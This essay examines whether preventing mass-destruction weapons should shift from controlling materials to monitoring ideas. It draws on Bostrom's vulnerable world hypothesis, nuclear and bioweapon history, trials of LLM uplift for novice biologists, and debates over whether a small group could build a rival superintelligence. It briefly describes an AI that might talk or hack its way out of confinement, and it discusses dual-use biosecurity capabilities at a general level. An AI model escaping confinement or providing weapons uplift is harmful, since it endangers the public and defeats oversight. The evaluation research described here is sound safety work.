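# Monitoring dangerous ideas and research rather than materials and hardware

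## What does it mean to guard against an idea instead of a material?

Governments try to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction mainly by controlling physical things. Inspectors account for enriched uranium, laboratories lock up dangerous pathogens, and export officials license specialised equipment and, more recently, advanced computer chips. These measures depend on the physical things being hard to get. A smaller literature, much of it by philosophers and technologists writing since 2000, considers the opposite case, in which anyone could get the materials and only a piece of knowledge is missing. Prevention would then have to target what scientists study, publish and possibly say to one another in private.

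### Easy nukes

The best-known illustration, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), begins with a real event. On 12 September 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard read a newspaper report of a speech in which Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and on the way thought of the nuclear chain reaction, the basis of both reactors and bombs. Physicists later established that a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if there had been an easy way to release nuclear energy, such as passing an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass.

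Known physics rules this out, but not because of the cost of the energy. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen estimates that a one-kiloton explosion releases a little over 4 trillion joules, which as electricity would sell wholesale for about $50,000. Bombs are expensive because the energy is hard to release, and in 1933 nobody yet knew how hard it was.

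In Bostrom's story, Szilard first tries to persuade his colleagues to stop publishing, as the real Szilard did. Few will agree unless he gives a reason, but explaining the reason would spread the dangerous knowledge. Meanwhile physics advances, and an insight that once took genius comes within reach of any inventive science student.

With Albert Einstein's help, he convinces President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside secure facilities. The government cannot tell the public why, which makes the ban hard to defend in Congress or in court. Universities close their physics departments, and the displaced students and professors speculate about the secret. Some of them work it out. A few tell friends to impress them, and an opponent of the ban may publish the secret on principle. Employees of the government laboratories let details slip, and spies carry the secret abroad. Even if the secret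 never leaked from America, scientists elsewhere would discover it independently.

This pessimism rests on simple probability. If each of *n* people has an independent chance *p* of releasing a secret, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 1 per cent, a hundred people give a 63 per cent chance of release, and five hundred give more than 99 per cent. Bostrom adds that the people need not be malicious. When many well-meaning people each judge for themselves whether publication would do good, the most mistaken of them decides for everyone, which he and two co-authors had earlier named the "unilateralist's curse".

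The remaining option is to control the glass, the metal and the batteries. No society could give up metal. A government could ban glass production and confiscate window panes, but shards would remain all over the landscape, and some people would hide batteries and magnets. The political will to try would probably come only after several cities had been destroyed. Enforcement would then require paid informants, frequent raids on homes and continuous digital monitoring, with penalties as harsh as execution on the spot. Bostrom calls this the optimistic version. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can assemble a bomb. Survivors still pass the insight down to their descendants, who can use it as soon as they relearn how to make sheet glass and electric generators.

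### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody could un-invent it. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. Bostrom's exact version is that if technology keeps developing, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless it has by then moved far enough out of the "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom defines this condition, which is the present world order, by three features.

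- States have limited capacity for preventive policing, that is, for surveillance and interception good enough to stop a forbidden act before it happens. They cannot make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
- The world has limited capacity for global governance. No reliable mechanism solves coordination problems between states where vital security interests are at stake.
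- Motives are diverse. Many actors pursue their own interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

The threshold for "devastation" is also defined, as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent lasting over a decade. Fifteen per cent of the population would now be about 1.2 billion people. That is more than double the share killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. World GDP fell by an estimated 15 per cent or less in the Great Depression.

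How easy a technology has to be before it crosses that line depends on how much harm one use does. Bostrom imagines a world where five semi-skilled people can build one bulky, few-kiloton bomb in a year of work, and most cities would probably survive. If the same team could, with the same effort, make a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, civilization would probably last only a few years. Very easy weapons cross the line because of the number of people willing to use them, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual. He thinks it plausible that this group includes more than one person in a million, or upwards of 8,000 people today.

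Bostrom uses "technology" in its widest sense, so scientific ideas, institutional designs and ideologies can be black balls, as machines can. He considers it an open question whether his vulnerable world hypothesis is true, but thinks the evidence gives nobody good reason to be confident that it is false. Nielsen calls the opposing view the "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that even with policing and governance as weak as they are now, people are extremely unlikely to gain capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable. He treats the two hypotheses as ends of a continuum.

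### Information hazards

The vocabulary for dangerous knowledge comes from Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or potential spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. False information can also do harm, but the definition excludes it. Three of the many types Bostrom lists relate directly to weapons.

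A data hazard lies in specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear bomb. An idea hazard is a general idea that is dangerous even without such details. The idea that a fission reaction could make a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared team needs, and sometimes showing that something is possible is enough to prompt others to work on it. An attention hazard arises when drawing attention to a dangerous idea causes harm, even if the idea is already public. Someone who wants to do damage has a vast number of methods to choose from and doesn't know which would work best, so experts who publicly discuss a society's worst vulnerabilities shorten the search.

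The types call for different handling. A censor can cut a sequence or a set of dimensions from a paper and leave the rest, but can't do the same with an idea short enough to say in one sentence. Attention hazards are even harder to handle, because suppressing information can create them. An adversary who notices that a government is hiding something learns that it is worth finding. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

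The same difficulty affects a proposal to deal with black balls in advance. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects that Bostrom treats invention as a blind draw from an urn. He argues that engineers build each technology on adjacent ones, so researchers could chart the space of possible technologies, find the dangerous regions and avoid them. The objection to the urn is fair, and Bostrom concedes that the metaphor needs modifying. But a detailed chart of the most dangerous technologies would itself be a serious information hazard, and somebody would have to guard it.

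### What a dangerous project needs

Anyone trying to build a weapon of mass destruction needs five things. The table gives a nuclear example of each and a control that acts on it.

| Ingredient | Nuclear example | A control that acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Accounting for stocks and guarding them |
| Equipment | Enrichment plants, reactors | Export licences and inspections |
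| Written knowledge | Weapon designs, technical papers | Classification, restraint by authors and journals |
| Tacit knowledge: practical skill that people learn by doing and can hardly pass on in writing | Experience in working plutonium and shaping explosives | Vetting of specialists and of applicants to sensitive laboratories |
| Intent | A group that wants to use the bomb | Deterrence, police and intelligence work |

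A project fails if any one of these is missing, so a control is most effective when it restricts the scarcest one. For nuclear weapons, that has been fissile material. In the 1970s Ted Taylor, a leading American bomb designer, told the writer John McPhee that he knew of a way to make a bomb that was so simple he did not want to describe it. According to *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026), the published remark prompted at least two people to work out plausible designs of their own. The remark was a pure attention hazard, but no home-made bomb followed because fissile material remained under fairly good control.

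The computer scientist Bill Joy gave an early description of the opposite situation in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). He contrasted nuclear weapons, which had required rare raw materials and protected information, with genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, which he expected individuals and small groups to be able to use without large facilities or rare materials. He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". "Easy nukes" is the limiting case of Joy's worry. Everyone has the materials and equipment, the skill needed is trivial, and once the idea is out, prevention can only target people's intent.

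Targeting intent is a poor way to guard against dangerous ideas. Bostrom estimates that halving the "apocalyptic residual", the people willing to devastate civilization, would cut the risk from very easy weapons by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows whether the devastation would take one willing user or thousands. If that uncertainty is spread evenly over four powers of ten, halving the number of willing users changes the outcome in only about 7.5 per cent of cases.

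Rules have been slow to adapt to any such change in what is scarce. Bostrom observes that American controls on dangerous pathogens still focus on access to samples, although biological information and technique are increasingly the main security concern.

### Four depths of oversight

A state that decided to guard knowledge could monitor it at four increasingly private levels. The first is publications (journals, preprints, patents and released computer code). The second is research activity, such as who receives funding, which experiments a laboratory runs and what it uses its computers for. The third is the private letters, messages and conversations in which researchers try out ideas long before they publish them, and the fourth is thought itself.

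Each depth of monitoring misses something that the next would catch. A censor of journals would have missed the expelled physicists in Bostrom's story, who talked among themselves but published nothing and had no laboratory. When Szilard finished his walk in 1933, he had a complete and dangerous idea but had told no one, so no inspector of papers, laboratories or mail could have known about it.

The claim to freedom also grows stronger from inquiry to speech to thought. Bostrom ends his 2011 paper by sketching an uncompromising liberal position that grants very wide freedom to inquiry, almost unlimited freedom to speech, and unlimited freedom to thought. He suggests that the strongest argument for this position may itself concern an information hazard, because norms of truth-seeking are fragile and each convenient exception could weaken them.

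Bostrom's own remedy for easy weapons is preventive policing of acts, rather than guarding ideas at any of these depths. He calls censorship "at best a stopgap measure" because other people can rediscover what a censor suppresses. He illustrates preventive policing with a wearable "freedom tag" that films its wearer all day. In principle, people under such a system could know how to make a bomb but would be stopped when they began to make one. Whether that works depends, as he says, on how long the preparations take, how visible they are, and whether an observer can tell them from innocent behaviour. If the preparations take minutes and look like ordinary life, the police have almost nothing to intercept, and there is pressure again to watch for the idea.

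### Ideas and a rival superintelligence

Artificial intelligence raises the problem in a different form. A superintelligence is an AI much more capable than humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, and a rival superintelligence is one that somebody builds outside, and possibly against, whatever authority is responsible for keeping the world safe. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom located the danger of such a system in its reasoning rather than in any machinery attached to it at the start, since it might talk or hack its way out of confinement and acquire machinery afterwards. Inspectors would therefore have no warhead or culture flask to look for. They could count chips for as long as the project needed a great many of them, but an algorithmic insight, meaning a new idea about how to build or train AI that yields more capability from the same hardware, lowers the number needed. If insights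 lowered it far enough, the necessary computers would be as common as glass and batteries, and the authority would have to worry about who had thought of what. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the fundamental danger of superintelligence is the power it confers and the way it lowers the barriers to other dangerous technologies. On that view, allowing a rival to appear would also create a fast new source of black balls.

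### Is mass destruction getting easier?

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the world is moving towards "easy nukes". In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), written while Bostrom's paper was circulating, he noted that many people in technology believed small groups could do ever more damage with guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes or computer hacking, but he had yet to see a data series showing such a trend for any of them. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who holds that a person working alone today cannot kill more people than one could 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quoted Anders Sandberg, a researcher on catastrophic risk, who had plotted an index of the lethality of weapons through history. The index rises faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. Per dollar, however, nuclear weapons are about as lethal as the AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons need large support teams.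 Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do.

Hanson also worried that policy built on extreme and unlikely scenarios might go wrong, just as lawyers say that "bad cases make bad law". In other extreme scenarios, stronger government is the catastrophe, and it is very hard to weigh one kind against the other. In his paper, Bostrom sets out the case for more surveillance but says almost nothing about the downsides, on the ground that they are well known.

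One reply is that the hypothesis concerns a threshold nobody has crossed, so the record of past damage is weak evidence about it. Nobody could have predicted Hiroshima from statistics on explosives up to 1938. Another is that biology may already be breaking the pattern. Nielsen writes in *Which Future?* that in 1900 the great powers could cause enormous mayhem but could not threaten human survival. By 1960 they plausibly could, but only by using a sizeable fraction of the world's resources. By 2026, he argues, bioengineering had put world-changing destruction plausibly within reach of smaller actors with far fewer resources. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, also worries most about biology. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026; excerpted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026), he fears that AI will make mass killing much easier for disturbed and unskilled people. He thinks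 attacks probably won't follow as soon as they become widely possible, but he worries that small chances will add up across millions of people and several years.

None of this provides the data series Hanson asked for. Nielsen's dates are a judgement about what actors could do, and he reports that some experts he has spoken to doubt that anyone will soon design viruses to order. Hanson's point therefore holds against people who say that a trend towards easy mass destruction is already on record. It has less force against Bostrom, whose argument requires only that a single black ball be possible. How seriously to take that possibility in biology depends a good deal on whether Kelly's lone individual lacks instructions or something harder to get online.

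## Is knowledge the only thing a would-be weapon builder lacks?

In the "easy nukes" scenario, ordinary people need only one idea to be able to build a bomb. Real weapons programmes needed much more, and their history gives some evidence of which ingredient was scarce. For nuclear weapons, there is also evidence from an experiment.

### The Nth Country Experiment

After France became the fourth nuclear power in 1960, American analysts began to worry about an "Nth country", their term for any state that might be next. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there could be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. In spring 1964, the Livermore laboratory in California, which designs nuclear weapons, set out to learn how far such a country could get without access to secrets. The National Security Archive (2025) has published records that show how the laboratory did this.

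The laboratory chose two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. They had to produce a credible design for a weapon that would give a small nation "a significant effect on their foreign relations". They could use Livermore's computers but could read only open literature. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, so that they couldn't tell from its members' reactions whether they were on the right track. They also needed security clearances, because any design they produced would be secret by law as soon as it existed.

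Livermore had expected the work to take a year, but it took three. Dobson and Selden had a complete first design by the end of 1965 and submitted a final one in December 1966. They had chosen the harder of the two types of bomb used in 1945, partly because it was more interesting. They believed they could have finished the simpler type much sooner. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the report, later told them that their device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima. The device was too big for a missile but would have fitted in an aircraft or a truck.

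The report's cost estimates show why material was the barrier. The design had taken about three person-years, but producing the plutonium would have required a reactor and processing plants costing about $60 million, several hundred staff, and about $10 million a year in running costs. Unlike their predecessors at Los Alamos, the wartime bomb laboratory, the physicists also already knew that a bomb could be built. That knowledge, an "idea hazard" in the vocabulary of information hazards, had been public since August 1945.

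The government released the summary report in the 1990s, and it caused a stir when the National Security Archive publicised it in 2003. As the historian Alex Wellerstein (2012) puts it in *Re-examining The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, an official study had found essentially no secrets left in nuclear weapon design. That reading needs some qualification, because the physicists were in the top quartile of American doctorates in their field, and Frank doubted that just any three could have done it. Two reviewers, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, also reported that Livermore's detailed calculations disagreed with the team's, although the Nuclear Museum notes that heavy redaction makes the extent of the disagreement unclear. Most importantly, the exercise showed that good physicists could work out a design from a library, but it left out the problems of engineering and fabrication, and nobody tried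 to build the device.

### Can a weapon be uninvented?

Frank himself doubted the popular belief that the secret of the bomb would fit on a few sheets of paper. He told officials that a stolen blueprint might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people would expect understanding to be much harder to transfer. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi built a theory of tacit knowledge on this point in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). Their definition, which *Physics Today* quotes, includes both knowledge that nobody has yet put into words and knowledge that perhaps nobody can put into words.

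MacKenzie and Spinardi drew on the history of weapons programmes and on interviews with designers. The founders of Los Alamos had expected the hard part to be producing plutonium and uranium. In *The Independent*, MacKenzie and Spinardi recalled that Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory because designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. Designers of later weapons said they relied on judgement learned from senior colleagues and from test results.

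Countries that started with good information still took years to build a bomb. Los Alamos carried out its first test a little over two years after opening. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, and its first test came four years after the end of the war. Britain had sent scientists to Los Alamos, but its first test came more than five years after it decided to build a bomb. Shortages of fissile material explain part of these delays, so the comparison suggests that tacit knowledge mattered but doesn't show how much.

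MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense have been uninvented. A state that wanted them again would have to reinvent much of the craft, even if it had the documents. The United States had a similar problem on a small scale in the 2000s, when the government found that it could no longer readily make Fogbank, a classified material in one of its warheads, because it had kept few records of the process and most of the people who knew it had left. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treated the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of making disarmament hard to reverse.

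Dobson and Selden had never worked at Los Alamos, but they reconstructed the outline of a design in under two years. Reinventing a weapon is quicker than inventing it because the designers know it can be done and general engineering has improved in the meantime. The loss of skills would therefore give the rest of the world some years of warning but not permanent safety. The loss would also make people a better target for oversight than papers, since experienced designers are few and a state that wants to start again has to recruit or train them.

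### Biology: money and staff were not enough

Biological weapons need no ingredient as rare as plutonium, so they are a better test of whether knowledge is what a would-be builder lacks. The best-documented attempt by a private group was by Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with thousands of members, some of them science graduates, and assets in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Between 1990 and 1995 it tried several times to spread biological agents in and around Tokyo, with no known deaths. From 1993 it also made the nerve agent sarin, which it used in a deadly attack in Matsumoto in June 1994 and in an attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 that killed 13 people.

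Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, and his colleagues interviewed imprisoned members of the cult for *Aum Shinrikyo: Insights Into How Terrorists Develop Biological and Chemical Weapons* (2011). The biological work depended on a handful of people, whose leader had graduate training in biology but little experience with such work. The cult rewarded loyalty, kept its teams secret and moved on from failures without finding out what had gone wrong. Tests years later showed that the bacteria it had released in one case were a harmless vaccine strain.

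Unlike clumsy lab work, that last mistake was one a competent adviser could have pointed out in a sentence. Aum failed through a mixture of missing skill, poor management and errors of fact. Only the missing skill was tacit knowledge, so Aum's failure is weaker evidence than people often claim that the need for tacit knowledge protects the public.

Even state programmes, which had better staff, lost know-how when work moved from one laboratory to another, according to Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who interviewed former Soviet and American weapons scientists for *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). The Soviet plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan received written procedures for an agent that military scientists had already mastered, but it still needed specialists from the older sites and several years of further work. Secrecy made things worse because the programme kept its scientists apart, so they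 could not learn from one another. A clandestine group has the same problem, because the precautions that hide it from the police also cut it off from advice.

Since then, one material barrier has become much lower. In 2002, researchers in New York announced that they had made infectious poliovirus from its published genetic sequence, without a natural sample, after about three years of work. In 2018, a Canadian team described making the much larger horsepox virus, reportedly in about half a year and for around $100,000. The price of made-to-order DNA has fallen by a factor of a hundred or more since 2000. Securing virus samples protects less when a laboratory can order the genes, so the remaining protection lies in screening those orders and in the skill needed to use them. Both teams were experts, and whether a beginner could do anything similar was a matter of opinion until researchers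 began to test it.

### Trials with beginners

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, recounts that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virologists at troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models could help beginners do the physical work. They recruited 153 people around Boston with almost no laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Half could use the internet but not AI, while the rest could also use the leading language models of mid-2025, with the filters for dangerous biology switched off. Everyone worked alone on five tasks that simulated the steps of making a virus, using harmless substitutes. The staff who scored the samples did not know which group they came from.

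Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, against five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The group with models did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent of those with models succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of those without. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model multiplies a beginner's chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Over the weeks, people with models came to find them less helpful, while those without increasingly believed they were missing out.

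The trial was too small to settle the main question. Its designers had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the model group to finish the core sequence, but few did. With so few finishers, the trial would have missed a true doubling of the odds almost two times in three. Participants also did not have to equip a laboratory, obtain materials or join the steps together, so even those who finished did not show that they could carry out a whole project.

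The low success rate also reflects flawed plans, as well as the tacit barrier. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the transcripts and notebooks with colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND. In one task, the original analysis had counted 56 people in the model group as choosing the right materials, of whom only 12 succeeded, which suggested that most had failed at the physical work. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a combination that could work, so up to 41 per cent of those with a sound plan had succeeded. The models had often given wrong advice, and the models of 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes.

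The effect is much larger for work done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 beginners difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Beginners with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models often did better still when working alone, which suggests that the beginners' involvement lowered the scores.

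The UK's AI Security Institute has done more to link plans to laboratory results. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the institute found that non-experts with an AI model were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as those with only the internet. Its internal studies also found that beginners could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that models were better than PhD-level experts at troubleshooting. These findings are hard to reconcile with the view that the Boston trial shows no amount of advice can make up for a lack of hands-on skill.

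### What the newest models add

In evaluations from the autumn of 2026, Anthropic asked specialists to work with its Claude Mythos 5.1 on catastrophic scenarios and rate its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median score was 2, which means the model gave specific information that saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Gains over the company's previous models were modest, and biologists who had also tested Mythos 5 rated the new model no higher. Nobody rated it the equal of a world-leading expert. Anthropic treats the model as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, though it says that it is hard to be sure. It judges that the model can't yet replace the rare specialists needed to develop new ones.

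In a defensive exercise for the same evaluation, five biologists each teamed up with an expert in using language models to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the teams included specialists in plant disease. Graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. The specialists' remaining advantage was noticing small technical problems that the model had not flagged.

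In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company Reflection tested whether its model helped novices plan the reconstruction of a virus more than Kimi K3, an existing model, did. It concluded that neither gave material help. But the trial could easily have missed a real effect, because it was small, one participant's result was far from the rest, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory.

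Machines are also taking over some of the handwork. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on biological tasks, an OpenAI model wrote and ran instructions that a laboratory robot followed to assemble DNA. A group with access to such a robot would need less manual skill, but someone would still have to load it and notice when something went wrong.

### Does AI turn skill into something one can ask for?

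The answer depends on what counts as "tacit" knowledge. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) distinguishes between judgement that experts could put into words but usually don't, bodily skill such as a steady hand, and knowledge spread across a team.

Models are best placed to supply the unspoken judgement that a would-be weapon builder lacks. Much of what a mentor tells a student about a failed experiment is written down in manuals, theses and forum posts, and a model can find the relevant piece when someone describes the failure. Text can't convey bodily skill, but lacking that skill may be less of an obstacle than the literature on weapons implies. Jia and colleagues estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision and weeks without it, but needs years to learn to diagnose unfamiliar failures. In the Boston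 trial, more than half of the internet-only group managed to grow cells, which the organisers had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor.

Working scientists interviewed for *Beyond the Desk* (2026) were more sceptical. They described judging samples by sight, touch and even smell. One said that AI could help with parts of an experiment but could not plan the whole, because that takes detailed knowledge of a particular laboratory's layout. Jia and colleagues accept that the need for such expert judgement is a real barrier, but they claim that the simplest routes to harm don't require it. This is the central disagreement, and neither side can demonstrate its position in public without creating an information hazard.

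A beginner who asks an AI model for help also has to recognise a bad answer. Anthropic's testers found that Mythos 5.1 offered optimistic plans, sometimes with guessed figures or errors of scale, and corrected them readily when challenged. Users who knew enough to challenge it caught the errors, but others carried them forward. Better models will make fewer such errors, so this obstacle for beginners is likely to weaken. For now, people with some training probably gain the most. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that experts in adjacent fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge.

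### When knowledge is the bottleneck

Knowledge is the scarce ingredient only if materials and equipment are easy to get and the missing knowledge can be passed on in words or supplied by an AI model. Materials and equipment are hard to get for nuclear weapons but increasingly easy for some work in biology. If the missing knowledge takes years of practice to acquire, a leaked paper changes little, and the authorities have time to notice a group that is learning.

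The work must also tolerate mistakes, or at least reveal them. Aum could not tell that its bacteria were harmless, so it could not learn from failure. A builder who gets quick, clear feedback can replace a good deal of expertise with repetition. Finally, someone must want to build the weapon and not be caught first.

Because a weapon builder must meet all these conditions, making one easier to meet raises the overall danger by a smaller factor. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what it would mean if a repeat of the Boston trial found that models made beginners five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. That increase would still be very serious, and the forecast concerned beginners. A trained biologist already has the skill and often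 the equipment, so a specific piece of missing knowledge is more likely to be the only obstacle.

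## Could an algorithmic insight alone let a small group build a rival superintelligence?

Just as a biologist needs cultures, reagents and a laboratory as well as knowledge, an AI developer needs computers, and the leading models have so far needed a great many of them. The largest training runs take on the order of 10^26 arithmetic operations (FLOP), a measure known as training compute. No small group can afford that much, so it would need an algorithmic insight that cut the compute required to an amount it could afford. People who have studied the question disagree to an unusual degree about whether such an insight exists.

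### The case for yes

*Foom & Doom 1* (2025), by Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, makes the fullest recent case that an algorithmic insight could be enough. Byrnes treats the brain as proof that an algorithm with human abilities can exist. The human cortex has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers, and he regards it as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings. The brain's design has to be simple enough to fit in the genome, and it changed little after the human line split from that of chimpanzees. Yet it enabled humans to invent farming, computers and rockets. Nobody knows how the algorithm works, but Byrnes thinks it has a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that researchers have yet to find.

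In his view, large language models lack this core, and their developers compensate with huge amounts of computing and engineering. He expects someone to find a different kind of algorithm. He guesses that one gaming graphics card would be enough to train a system from scratch to match human ability and speed, with a thousandth of the compute that language models took in 2022.

Byrnes also expects very little work to remain after the first impressive result. He estimates that getting from a system that looks irrelevant to a superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research, while *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, puts it at millions. Byrnes's estimate is low because he thinks a system with the core would learn robotics or industrial design as people do, without a separate project to teach it. Tens of thousands of actors around the world could then train a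 superintelligence. Knowing where all the big data centres are would help governments only a little. They would have to regulate researchers who experiment with small models and post the results online, and Byrnes considers such regulation so unlikely that he sees no point in discussing it.

These numbers are guesses, as Byrnes says, but his computing estimate is less eccentric than it sounds. In a 2020 review for Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough to match what the brain does. At that rate, a person's upbringing and education over thirty years, or about a billion seconds, would take roughly 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of a 10^26 FLOP run.

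The brain is much weaker evidence of how many person-years the research would take. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce it, and neuroscientists have failed to copy it after decades of trying, even with working brains to study. A single human-level system is also not a superintelligence, so its builders would have to run many copies or speed it up, either of which would take more chips than they used for training. Byrnes replies that the world will already contain enough chips to run hundreds of millions of such systems. But other people own those chips, and they can refuse to rent them out and can guard them against theft, so controlling hardware would still have some value in his scenario.

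### An argument that began in 2008

Byrnes takes one side of an old dispute. In late 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, debated the economist Robin Hanson on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky argued that a few deep insights could take one team's program from unimpressive to far beyond human ability in weeks or less, because at some point it would become good enough to improve its own design. He compared this to the first nuclear reactor, where the chain reaction died away until each neutron produced slightly more than one successor, and then grew by itself. Byrnes expects the same sudden jump but doesn't think it requires self-improvement. He thinks that if the core is simple enough, human researchers could reach superintelligence themselves.

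Hanson doubted that such a core exists. He thought software improves the way economies do, through a great many small innovations that mostly help with particular tasks. Competitors copy these innovations or buy them from one another, so a small team could get far ahead only by out-inventing everyone else combined. One of his examples was Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory developed the computer mouse in the 1960s as part of a plan to use better tools to build still better tools. The tools spread to everybody, and Engelbart's group never got far ahead.

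Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, made a related economic argument to Yudkowsky in 2021. He argued that when many people are looking for an extremely profitable result, somebody usually builds a slightly worse version first. Somebody would therefore probably have found at least part of any cheap and lucrative breakthrough already. Byrnes concedes that such sudden breakthroughs are rare, but he lists as exceptions wheels on suitcases, a new shape of baseball bat that became popular in 2025, Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction.

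The suitcase and the bat show that people can overlook a simple, profitable idea for decades, but neither idea brought a great new power. The chain reaction did, but building the first bomb took an enormous industrial project, which finished twelve years after Szilard's walk. This suggests that one person can suddenly have a decisive idea but can't carry it out alone.

Progress in AI since 2008 has supported parts of both views. One general kind of program now writes code, answers legal questions and plans experiments, whereas Hanson had given more weight to accumulating knowledge about particular subjects. But this progress came through rising spending at several competing firms, which released a long series of weaker products first, much as Hanson and Christiano would have predicted.

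Recent results also count against Byrnes's premise that language models will stall. On Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, OpenAI's o3 scored 149 in the spring of 2025. Anthropic's best unreleased model scored 186.3 in November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press. But continued progress in language models would not rule out an undiscovered algorithm that needs much less compute, and the small-group scenario depends on that possibility.

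### What the proof of the Riemann hypothesis adds

Byrnes gave another example of an answer that clever people might miss: a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Whoever proved it would win a million dollars and lasting fame. Byrnes pointed out that nobody took the lack of a proof to mean that none existed, or that any proof had to be long. Many proofs are elegant in hindsight but took great labour to find. AI helped produce a proof of the hypothesis in November 2026.

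This bears out his narrower point, since a solution existed and able people with every incentive to find it missed it for 167 years. The example would support the idea of a short hidden insight only if the proof is short and uses methods that earlier mathematicians already had. A long proof that builds on decades of other people's theory would better support Hanson's view, since the final step would look sudden only to people who had ignored the earlier ones.

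Even a short proof would be an imperfect guide to AI. A mathematical problem can look untouched until somebody solves it, because a partial proof wins no prize. In AI, firms have a reason to adopt every partial improvement to a training method, because it saves money immediately. Mathematicians also knew exactly what they were trying to prove, while nobody can yet state what the core of intelligence is.

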